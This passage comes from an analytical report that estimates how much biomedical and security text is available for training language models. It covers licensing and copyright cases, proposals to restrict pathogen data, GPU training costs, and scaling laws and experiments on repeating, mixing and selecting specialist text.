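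Most security writing on the web is also free to read but under ordinary copyright. FineWeb's open licence covers the collection but does not give permission on behalf of the people who wrote the pages. The same uncertainty about permission applies to security corpora filtered from FineWeb, including the public parts of PRIMUS and RedSage.

### How much biomedical writing is behind a paywall

About 28 million papers listed in PubMed, or 70% of the index, have no full text in PMC. Some are free on publishers' websites or in university repositories. If between a fifth and two fifths of the 28 million are free in this way, 17 to 23 million papers, or about 40% to 60% of PubMed, are behind paywalls or exist only on paper.

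Many of these papers are old, and many are letters or short reports. Using 3,500 tokens as a low guess for the average length and OpenMedText's 7,400 as the high value gives:

low: 17 million papers × 3,500 tokens = 60 billion tokens

high: 23 million papers × 7,400 tokens = 170 billion tokens

*The State of OA* (Piwowar et al., 2018) estimated that at least 28% of all scholarly articles were free to read, rising to 45% of those published in 2015. PMC's growth suggests that biomedicine has since gone further. PMC adds about half as many articles each year as PubMed adds records, but some of those articles are old, so roughly half of new papers, or slightly fewer, have a free copy in PMC. The paywalled share is therefore falling, mostly because new papers are more often free, and older paywalled papers will stay closed unless publishers release them.

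The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires papers from research it funds to be public in PMC on the day of publication if a journal accepted them on or after 1 July 2025. Previously, authors could delay release for up to twelve months. The accepted manuscript is nearly as useful for training as the published article. Under NLM's (2026) definition, it includes every revision from peer review and all the tables and graphics, and lacks only the journal's copyediting and formatting.

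Ending the delay on public access to NIH-funded papers will matter more to readers than to people training models. Authors already had to deposit these papers, so the change mainly makes one year's worth available sooner. If NIH grants support about 100,000 papers a year, this is a one-time gain of 0.7 to 1.0 billion tokens, about 1% of the open biomedical total. The deposited manuscripts also fall under PMC's mining terms unless their authors choose an open licence.

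Publishers have begun to sell access to AI companies. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced an agreement with Microsoft that included an initial fee of at least 10 million dollars, and Wiley reported 23 million dollars from a licence for academic and professional books. These fees are an ordinary business expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. The agreements do not make the text available to anyone else, but if the company publishes its model's weights, others can use what the model learned from the text.

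Websites are also trying to keep crawlers out, partly because of the cost. Authors Alliance cites a report that AI companies' bots account for as much as 97% of the traffic of some open-source projects. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that within about a year, new instructions to crawlers had put off limits at least 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web collection, and at least 28% of those from its most actively maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore these instructions, which also don't remove pages from existing copies of the web. They therefore restrict the supply of future text more than past text, and mainly for trainers who obey them.

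### Private records and closed security text

Hospital notes may be the largest body of biomedical text that outsiders cannot obtain. The University of Florida and Nvidia trained GatorTron, a clinical language model, on more than 82 billion words of de-identified notes from the university's health system. That is about 110 billion tokens, more than the high estimate for all open biomedical papers, preprints, abstracts and protocols. Much of the text is probably routine and repetitive, because doctors copy earlier notes into later ones.

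In security, companies commonly publish a model but do not release the text it was trained on. Suryanto and colleagues compare six earlier efforts to train language models for security. Four released the model, but only PRIMUS released the data. Cisco has not released its corpus for Foundation-Sec-8B, and Google has not released the data behind SecGemini, which also draws on live threat intelligence. RedSage is more open, with public datasets, models and code, but its team does not redistribute the copyrighted parts of its collection, so other teams would have to gather those themselves.

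Keeping a corpus closed only partly protects it if the weights of a model trained on it are published. Anyone can download Foundation-Sec-8B and build on what it learned from Cisco's text by training it further, although without access to the corpus they cannot check the text for errors or use it to train a larger model.

Commercial threat intelligence consists of reports on attackers and their methods that companies write for paying subscribers. No public count of these reports exists. If ten large vendors had each written 2,000 substantial reports a year for ten years, and these were as long as the longer public reports, they would total about 0.7 billion tokens. The vendors' raw data on attacks is far larger, but most of it is machine records rather than prose.

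Governments, criminals and companies that trade in exploits also know of undisclosed vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits for such vulnerabilities and found that they remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. They involve very little text, since even 5,000 unpublished exploits with 10,000 tokens of code and notes each would total only 50 million tokens. They are valuable to attackers because they are unknown, and a token count doesn't measure that value.

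| Terms of access | Biomedical example | Tokens (billions) | Security example | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain or open licence | PMC Open Access Subset | 42–68 | CVE records | 0.05–0.13 |
| Free to read | Other articles in PMC | 32–56 | Security prose on the web | 2–30 |
| Free to mine under conditions | bioRxiv and medRxiv | 2.2–4.8 | – | – |
| Paid | Subscription journals | 60–170 | Threat intelligence | About 0.7, a guess |
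| Private or secret | One health system's notes | About 110 | Unpublished exploits | About 0.05, a guess |

### Universities, companies and states

A university laboratory that follows the rules can read most subscription journals but can't easily train on them. The *Elsevier Text and Data Mining (TDM) License* lets researchers mine articles their institution subscribes to, non-commercially and using a personal access key. It also sets conditions on what they may distribute, such as including a link to the article with any extract. Cambridge University Press's *Open access policies* require no separate agreement but also permit only non-commercial mining of content the researcher can lawfully access. It is doubtful whether a laboratory could publish the weights of a model trained this way, since others might then use the model commercially.

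Technical limits can be just as restrictive. Berkeley Lab's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, a guide for staff at a US national laboratory, lists a limit of 200 results per query for the engineering society IEEE. JSTOR, a journal archive, offers data on up to 25,000 articles at a time, but the data consist of word frequencies, key terms and short runs of words. Historians can use these to trace the spread of an idea, but they are of little use for training a language model, which requires the words in order.

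The law also varies by country. European Union rules let research organisations mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and publishers cannot remove that right by contract. Others in the EU have a weaker right to mine, because copyright owners can opt out in advance. A university in the EU can therefore mine its subscribed journals for scientific research even if the publisher's terms forbid it.

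Companies willing to risk a lawsuit have obtained much more text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors, federal judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections. He ruled that training on books and scanning purchased print books were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The settlement excluded duplicates and books without a timely US copyright registration, so it covered about 7% of the copies.

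Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, decided a similar case in Meta's favour, largely because the authors suing Meta had offered too little evidence that its model harmed the market for their books. Their lawyers had cited internal records showing that Meta downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from unlicensed collections. Much of that would be scanned pages and images, so the total is a poor measure of how much text Meta downloaded. *The Atlantic* reported in March 2025 that one collection Meta had used contained 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers, but this does not establish how many of the papers Meta trained on, if any.

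If a third of those 81 million papers are biomedical, the collection has about 27 million biomedical papers, close to the number of PubMed papers that PMC lacks. Paywalls are barely an obstacle for a trainer willing to use such a source. A lawsuit over papers might also cost less per item than one over books, because US law ties the highest damages to registration and publishers probably register few individual articles.

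State-linked groups have still less reason to worry about copyright. In 2018 the US Justice Department charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes of academic data from about 320 universities, partly on behalf of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. States can also use the law to obtain unpublished information. Since September 2021, China has required companies that sell network products there to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to a government ministry within two days, often well before the public learns of them.

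The open subset, the other PMC articles and the subscription journals together contain 134 to 294 billion tokens. Open biomedical sources contain an estimated 49 to 94 billion, so a trainer that ignores the law gets only about three times as much text. The gain is probably smaller for security prose, because most of it is already free to read. The text that only a state has is mainly secret material, which may be valuable but is a small share of the total.

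### Proposals to restrict biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes making a small part of biological data harder for AI developers to obtain. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. The higher levels cover data on how particular viruses behave, and the highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity.

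Controls become stricter with each level. For sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend secure research environments, where approved scientists bring their programs to the data and can take out only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY does this with health records in England. Models trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay in the environment. Existing environments have not handled large AI training runs, so training models there would need new computing clusters or agreements with cloud companies.

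The case for controls rests partly on experiments with models of proteins and genomes. ESM3, a protein model, did worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on human viruses after a similar exclusion, and further training on the missing sequences improved its predictions. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that such filtering is effective but may not hold up against later training. Leaving data out therefore achieves less when anyone can download it and train the model on it.

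These experiments support the principle better than the particular levels. They mostly concern genetic and protein sequences, many of which are already public, while the proposed controls would apply only to newly created data. The strictest levels depend on functional data, which links a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming this data is especially important and that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the levels would need revision.

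Supporters of restrictions accept that data should remain open by default. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, calls for restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly reviewing whether the restrictions are still needed. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the approach, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the *Science* article, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where downloads can't be traced.

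Advocates of open science object that scientists most need to share data quickly during a new outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that the first genome of the new coronavirus became public on 10 January 2020, and that vaccine makers were using it and early structural studies well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Studies of how the virus entered human cells would probably have fallen under the higher levels of control. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 an expert panel would have had to recognise the outbreak as significant before its scale was clear. An automatic exemption for any newly discovered human virus would avoid this delay, but it would leave open some of the data that the controls are meant to protect.

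NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes limiting who can use each tool according to its risk. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the governance of biological data separately from that of general AI models and biological tools.

None of the data levels is designed to restrict journal prose. Pannu says the concern is models trained on DNA rather than off-the-shelf chatbots, so almost all of the open biomedical literature would remain available to people training language models. The boundary is less clear for databases that trainers turn into sentences, as Seo and colleagues did with records of protein binding. If a restricted table held the same kind of measurements, a written version would disclose just as much, so the controls would have to cover both. Papers are harder to classify, because an article may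 summarise restricted results in a paragraph or include them in full as a supplementary file.

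## Scaling laws and the cost of training on a small corpus

Training a large open-weight model on all the open biomedical text once costs about $130,000 in rented computing, and one pass through a typical security corpus costs about $4,000. Few organizations that want such a model would find these sums prohibitive. The benefit of spending more depends mainly on how much a model improves when it is trained on the same text again. Researchers estimate this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text.

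### The cost rule

Researchers measure training cost in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The usual estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing the tokens of a very long document with one another.

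Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a corpus of 100 billion tokens, slightly more than the high estimate for open biomedical papers, abstracts, preprints and protocols:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP

Language models are trained on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, a common model from 2022, can in theory do almost 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format most used for training. In practice, training reaches about 40% of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run takes about 29,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 128 GPUs would finish it in nine and a half days.

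The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 per hour for an H100 since 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, the run costs $131,000. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* cites a lower rent from the research company Silicon Data, nearly $3 per hour in August, or $88,000 for the run. A buyer in Beijing bid 88,000 yuan per month for each H100 unit in October, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. If a unit is a server with eight GPUs, that is about 15 yuan per GPU-hour, or slightly over $2.

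These prices have been rising. Silicon Data's figure for the start of 2026 was just under $2, so the same run would have cost about $58,000 then. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand for AI services. Computing has become much cheaper over the decades, but forecasters cannot assume that prices will fall in a single year.

### A check against Meditron-70B

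*MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) describes a real run of this kind. The run continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 on 48.1 billion tokens, nearly all medical, using 128 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs for 332 hours. The compute rule gives 2.0 × 10²² FLOP for this run.

They report that the cluster worked at 42.3% of its theoretical peak, but this doesn't confirm the rule. Their figure for operations per second is exactly 6 × 70 billion × 40,200, where 40,200 is the number of tokens processed per second, so they must have used the rule to calculate it. The peak does set an independent upper limit. At full speed the cluster could have done 4.8 × 10²² operations in 332 hours, so the true number was at most 2.4 times what the rule gives.

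The measured GPU time is a better check. The run took 42,496 A100 GPU-hours, which scales to 88,000 for 100 billion tokens. An H100 has about 3.2 times the peak speed of an A100, so at the same efficiency, training on H100s would take about 28,000 GPU-hours, within 5% of the estimate above.

The final run is only part of the cost. Hernández Cano and colleagues first tested six mixtures of text on a model with 7 billion parameters. If each trial made one pass over its data, the trials processed about 240 billion tokens in total and used half as much computing as the final run. Failed runs, text extraction and salaries cost extra, so a sensible budget would be at least twice the $131,000.

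Instruction tuning takes far less compute than continued pretraining. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) reports 213 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter medical model, or less than seven hours on 32 GPUs. Its training data includes generated questions and answers, and the run appears to be instruction tuning, so the figure is a poor guide to the compute that continued pretraining needs.

### Sparse models and smaller corpora

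Many recent open-weight models are sparse. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. The rule for estimating training compute therefore counts only the active parameters, those that a token passes through. A hypothetical sparse model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, needs 2.4 × 10²² FLOP for 100 billion tokens. That is less than the 70-billion-parameter model needs. Counting all 600 billion parameters would overstate the compute by a factor of fifteen.

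But all of the sparse model's parameters still have to fit in memory. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and the quantities used to update them, so the sparse model needs 9.6 terabytes, or 120 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 14 of these GPUs. Sparse models also tend to use the hardware less efficiently because tokens must move between GPUs to reach their experts. At half the efficiency, the run would cost $150,000 instead of $75,000.

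For security, take a corpus of 3 billion tokens. This is a little more than the highest total from counting known sources.

| Model | Tokens (billions) | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $3 per hour | Cost at $4.50 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 100 | 4.2 × 10²² | 29,000 | $88,000 | $131,000 |
| Sparse, 40 billion active | 100 | 2.4 × 10²² | 17,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
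| 8 billion parameters | 100 | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 3,300 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 70 billion parameters | 3 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 875 | $2,600 | $3,900 |
| Sparse, 40 billion active | 3 | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 500 | $1,500 | $2,250 |
| 8 billion parameters | 3 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 100 | $300 | $450 |

Even sums like these can matter to a university team. Suryanto and colleagues trained on only a quarter of RedSage's corpus to save money. At Nebius's price, training a model of 8 billion parameters on that quarter costs about $1,800, compared with about $7,000 for the whole corpus. Their hardware may have been slower, and they presumably ran other experiments, but they probably saved thousands of dollars rather than millions.

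Training a leading model from scratch takes far more compute. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 12,000 times the 100-billion-token run. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. Meta's Llama 3 70B took just under 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so continuing its pretraining on 100 billion specialist tokens would add less than 1% to the compute Meta had already used.

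### What a repeated token is worth

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind and takes its name from the model Chinchilla:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other values to the results of many training runs. E is the loss from the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text.

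The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended it to repeated text by replacing D with D′, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, or epochs minus one. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at about 15 from experiments with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

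Four epochs mean three repeats, so

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − exp(−3/15)) = 3.7U.

The fourfold pass is worth 3.7 times the unique text, almost as much as if all of it had been new. Forty epochs mean 39 repeats, so

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − exp(−39/15)) = 14.9U.

Ten times the computing thus gives only four times the effective data. However many epochs the trainer adds, D′ can never exceed 16U.

| Epochs | Worth in fresh text | Value of one more token, compared with a fresh one |
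|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7U | 82% |
| 10 | 7.8U | 55% |
| 16 | 10.5U | 37% |
| 40 | 14.9U | 7% |
| No limit | 16.0U | 0% |

There is good evidence that repeating data for a few epochs does little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens. The law failed at 44 epochs, when loss started to rise partway through training. The formula cannot represent this rise because D′ never falls.

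### When repetition does harm

This rise is overfitting. The model learns the particular sentences in its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting new ones. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for it to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + P × R × N / U

D now counts all tokens processed, including repeats, and P is another fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the unique text. In their experiments, each extra epoch did more damage than the one before, so their most detailed version makes the penalty grow faster than R.

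They tested each law by training the model it predicted to be best. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 law gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one (perplexity is another measure of prediction error, and lower is better). The new law also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published results better than their own law did. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) similarly reports that a law with an overfitting penalty generally fitted its observations best.

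Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs falls as model size increases. With 1 billion unique tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. In four-epoch runs with 1 billion parameters, a repeated token was worth 0.59 of a fresh one on average. Such a run is therefore worth one pass over 1 + 3 × 0.59 = 2.8 times as much fresh text, well below the 3.7 times that the 2023 law gives.

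A 70-billion-parameter model on a small security corpus is far outside the range of these experiments. It has 23 parameters for every unique token, while Chai and Xiong's 2-billion-parameter model had two. They express the extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte of text, as

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07,

where z is the number of extra epochs times the parameters per unique token. Four epochs over 3 billion tokens give z = 70 and an extra loss of 1.9 bits per byte. A good model's entire loss on English prose is usually below one bit per byte, so the formula can't be right for a pretrained model of this size.

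*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a paper by the company DatologyAI, provides the most direct evidence on a model that has already been pretrained. The company pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion general tokens, then continued training separate copies on only chemistry text, written music or mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens of each. In all three fields, loss on held-out specialist text began to rise after roughly five epochs. Each model had about three parameters per unique specialist token, which is closer to the ratio in the security case but still only a seventh of it.

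### How much specialist text pretraining replaces

A base model already knows grammar and a good deal of science, so it should need less specialist text than a model trained from scratch. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this head start for Python code. They trained some models on Python from scratch and others after pretraining on ordinary text. They then worked out how much more Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, T:

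T = k × Fᵅ × Nᵝ

F is the amount of specialist text in characters, and N is again the number of parameters. For a model going from ordinary text to Python, the estimates were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

In one example, a model with 40 million parameters continued training on 300,000 characters of Python. Its earlier pretraining was worth about 1,000 times that much code. The fitted formula gives about 470 times for the same case, so it describes the overall trend better than individual runs.

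When specialist text is scarce, T is much larger than F, and almost all of the model's effective data comes from the head start. Because α is small, ten times as much specialist text then increases the effective data by a factor of only 10^0.18, or 1.5. A model ten times as large increases it by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4. By this law, a trainer with little text would gain more from a larger model than from more text, and the larger model requires more computing.

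The result also depends on what the base model was trained on. When half of the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096, and ten times as much Python increased the effective data by only 25%. Today's base models have already been trained on many biomedical papers, so additional biomedical text may have a similarly small effect.

These constants may not hold for medicine or security. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python and pretrained on 24 billion characters of text, thousands of times less than Alibaba used for Qwen3. The formula applies only when the specialist text is less than a tenth of what a model would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. When Python was plentiful, pretraining made their smallest models worse than models trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the weights had become hard to change, but that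 large models might behave differently.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula:

L = E + (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β

Here p is essentially the number of pretraining tokens, and f is the amount of specialist data. More pretraining shrinks the part with A but leaves G, which only specialist data can reduce. Calculating how much specialist data would replace the pretraining gives

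equivalent data = f × ((G + A) / (G + A × p^−α))^(1/β).

The multiplier doesn't depend on f, so ten times the specialist text always gives ten times the effective data. The two laws therefore differ on whether a trainer with little text should look for more. Under Hernandez and colleagues' constants, using a larger model is the better choice, while under the 2024 formula new text is much more valuable. Continuing the pretraining of several sizes of the same model on different-sized samples of one biomedical corpus would show which law is more accurate.

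### Mixing specialist and general text

Mixing in general text lets a model reread specialist text more often before it overfits. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 experiments at Apple with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce text was in German, French or Swahili in some experiments, and mathematics, scientific papers or Wikipedia in others. If a share h of D training tokens comes from U unique specialist tokens, the model reads the specialist text

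r = h × D / U

times. The best value of r rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. Larger models overfitted sooner, but their lowest loss was still better than that of smaller models.

The best share of scarce text can be quite low. With 50 million German tokens, it ranged from 9.5% of the mixture for the smallest model to 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. To predict such results, Sedova and colleagues calculate the effective data as

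(1 − h) × D + τ × D′,

where D′ is the repetition formula from 2023 applied to the scarce text, and τ sets how much its tokens are worth compared with general ones. D′ levels off, but the general tokens keep adding value.

Making full use of a small corpus this way takes a lot of compute. Reading 3 billion security tokens 15 times as half of a mixture means processing 90 billion tokens in total. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that costs about $118,000 at Nebius's price, 30 times as much as one pass over the security text alone. If the security text is only a tenth of the mixture, the cost rises to about $590,000. Reading 100 billion biomedical tokens 15 times as half of a mixture costs $3.9 million.

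Sedova and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, whereas *D-CPT Law* (2024) covers continued pretraining. It predicts the best ratio of general to specialist text, so trainers don't have to test many ratios. A second version of the law reduces the number of experiments needed for a new field. This could save money, since Hernández Cano and colleagues' trial mixtures used half as much compute as their final run.

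What counts as specialist text can matter as much as the ratio. Sedova and colleagues treated high-quality web pages as the scarce text. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 when they selected the top 1% and 2.33 when they selected from roughly the top tenth. The broader selection did better because the model repeated it less. This favours a low threshold when filtering security text from the web, even though more irrelevant pages get through.

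The best time to mix in specialist text is during pretraining, which has already ended for anyone who downloads a finished model. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, models trained on specialist text throughout pretraining, as 1% to 5% of the mixture, ended with a lower specialist loss than models trained on it only afterwards. At 5%, they had been through the text about 33 times before the specialist stage began, yet they overfitted less during that stage. Adding general text to the later stage did not make up for the difference. The paper predicts the best share of specialist text by treating test loss as the sum of the training loss, which falls during pretraining, and the gap between training and test loss, which grows.

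A model's original developers therefore get more from a small corpus than people who adapt the model later. This limits what outsiders can add to an open-weight model, but also means that specialist text the developers included may have had a larger effect than expected from its share of the pretraining data.

### The budget at which text becomes the limit

For a model of fixed size, the repetition law shows when training becomes data-limited, meaning that more text would help more than more compute. Suppose the compute budget covers k epochs over U unique tokens. With ten times the text, nearly all the tokens processed would be fresh, so the training would be worth about kU unique tokens. With ten times the compute instead, its value would approach the ceiling of 16U. More text therefore helps more once k exceeds about 16.

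Overfitting lowers this number. Suppose the best run makes five passes and repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average, which is roughly what Chai and Xiong found for models trained from scratch on small budgets. Training is then worth at most U + 4U × 0.5 = 3U fresh tokens, however much compute is available, and text becomes the limit after about three epochs. The next table gives the cost of reaching each point with a 70-billion-parameter model at $4.50 per GPU-hour.

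| Assumption | Epochs at which text becomes the limit | 3 billion security tokens | 100 billion biomedical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting after about five epochs | 3 | $12,000 | $390,000 |
| The 2023 repetition law | 16 | $63,000 | $2.1 million |

If either assumption is roughly right, a small company would run short of security text before it ran short of money. Reaching the same point in biomedicine would take a budget about 33 times as large because there is that much more text. A university laboratory would probably still be limited by compute in biomedicine, while a large AI company would not.

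### Where the laws may not hold

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens in a medical paper are ordinary words. A model could lower its loss by learning the style of journal articles while learning few new facts. It could also learn one important procedure without visibly changing the average. During training, Meditron-70B's loss fell steadily, but some of its medical test scores dropped below those of the original Llama 2. Predicted loss is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can help with expert work.

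These formulas also assume that the unique text is new to the model. Recent base models were probably already trained on much of PubMed Central, so the first row of the repetition table may overstate how much the text adds.

A trainer can always choose a larger model, which makes compute scarcer again. For a model with 700 billion active parameters, one pass over the biomedical corpus would cost $1.3 million and four passes more than $5 million. The results on model size support choosing a larger model, at least among models small enough to test. The limit is then the largest released model that the trainer can afford to run.

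Synthetic text has a similar effect because generating it also takes compute. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of what training on it takes, but generation usually uses GPUs less efficiently. If a 70-billion-parameter model generates 1 trillion tokens at a quarter of the FLOP per second assumed above for training, the tokens cost about $1.7 million. Training a model of the same size on them costs another $1.3 million. The total is about 23 times the cost of training on the biomedical corpus once. Whether this is worth paying for depends on how much a model learns from reworded text.

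## Experiments on repeating, selecting, rewriting and withholding text

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is only loosely related to how well it answers expert questions. Several teams have therefore trained the same model on different versions of a text and compared the results. Selecting better biomedical paragraphs raised test scores by less than a point. Making fuller use of a small corpus, or having a model rewrite it, helped much more but took far more compute. Only the selection experiment used biomedical papers, and most of the others used web pages, encyclopedia articles or books, so they are indirect evidence about biomedical and security text.

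### Selecting biomedical paragraphs

Touchent and colleagues tested Biomed-Enriched, their labelled copy of the PMC Open Access Subset, by continuing the pretraining of Ai2's OLMo2-7B. They started from a checkpoint saved before the model's final stage of training on knowledge-rich text. They trained the model on each version of the corpus for 33.6 billion tokens with identical settings, which took about 8,700 GPU-hours.

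| Version of the corpus | Average score on nine medical tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 59.09 |
| All articles, unchanged | 60.41 |
| Paragraphs of low educational quality removed | 60.29 |
| Mainly clinical articles repeated ten times | 58.70 |
| Articles with patient cases repeated ten times | 59.81 |
| Labels added before each paragraph | 60.07 |
| Filter, repetition and labels combined | 61.08 |

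The model trained on the combined version matched the final score of the model trained on unchanged articles after about a third of the training, or roughly 11 billion tokens. This gain may not come from selection alone, because the combined version also repeats clinical and French articles and labels paragraphs by type. The quality filter alone did slightly worse than no filter.

Compared with training on the unchanged articles, repeating clinical articles raised the model's score on a test of professional medicine by 4.0 points but lowered its score on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, by 2.9 points. The average score fell below that of the original model.

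These differences are small and may be partly due to chance. More than half of the gain from the unchanged articles comes from one test, college medicine, where the model answered 11 more of 173 questions correctly. Six of the nine tests have fewer than 300 questions. If the questions were random samples, the average would have a standard error of about one point. Comparing models on the same questions reduces this error, but the 0.67-point difference between the combined version and the unchanged articles could still easily be luck. Repeat runs with different random seeds would help determine whether it is.

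Training on 33.6 billion tokens of unchanged medical and biological papers raised the model's average score by only 1.3 points, which may matter more than the ranking. Perhaps the model's earlier training had already covered most of what journal articles could add on these questions. The tests largely cover textbook knowledge, so they may also miss much of what the model learned from research papers.

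### Getting more out of the same text

When the training budget is fixed, new text works better than repeated text, as Yu and colleagues found when they tested deduplication for PRIMUS. *Pre-training under infinite compute* examines training on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With ordinary training the model soon overfits, but two changes let it keep improving.

The simpler change is stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so makes it harder for the model to memorize particular sentences. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept getting better, following

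loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the limit of 3.43, so making it much larger would gain very little.

An ensemble gets past that limit by averaging the predictions of several models trained on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of documents. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any one of them. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the standard method would with an estimated 3.75 times as much text. The often-quoted figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

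Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of them, but a single model can be trained to keep most of the benefit. A new model with 300 million parameters, trained on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The experiment closest to specialist training continued the pretraining of Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical web pages. The full collection has 73 billion tokens, but most runs used only 4 billion.

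| Training | Unique tokens (billions) | Average score on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 24.25 |
| Original settings | 4 | 30.59 |
| Smaller batches | 4 | 34.48 |
| Smaller batches, several epochs | 4 | 35.82 |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 4 | 40.58 |
| Original settings | 73 | 39.23 |

A batch is the text a model processes between adjustments to its weights, so smaller batches mean more adjustments for the same amount of text. Compared with the score under the original settings, better use of 4 billion tokens added 10.0 points, while using all 73 billion tokens added 8.6. So extra computing made up for having one eighteenth of the text.

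This comparison favors the smaller corpus, however, because the 73-billion-token run kept the original settings, and smaller batches might have raised its score too. The ensemble also did not necessarily save computing. Eight models that each make three passes over 4 billion tokens process 96 billion tokens in total, more than the single run on the full collection. Weight decay, which had helped so much in training from scratch, did not help here.

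Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable subject, because a model can improve at it by practising the same methods on a limited number of problems. Practice cannot teach a model which receptor a drug binds to if the training text never mentions the drug.

### Turning a small corpus into a large one

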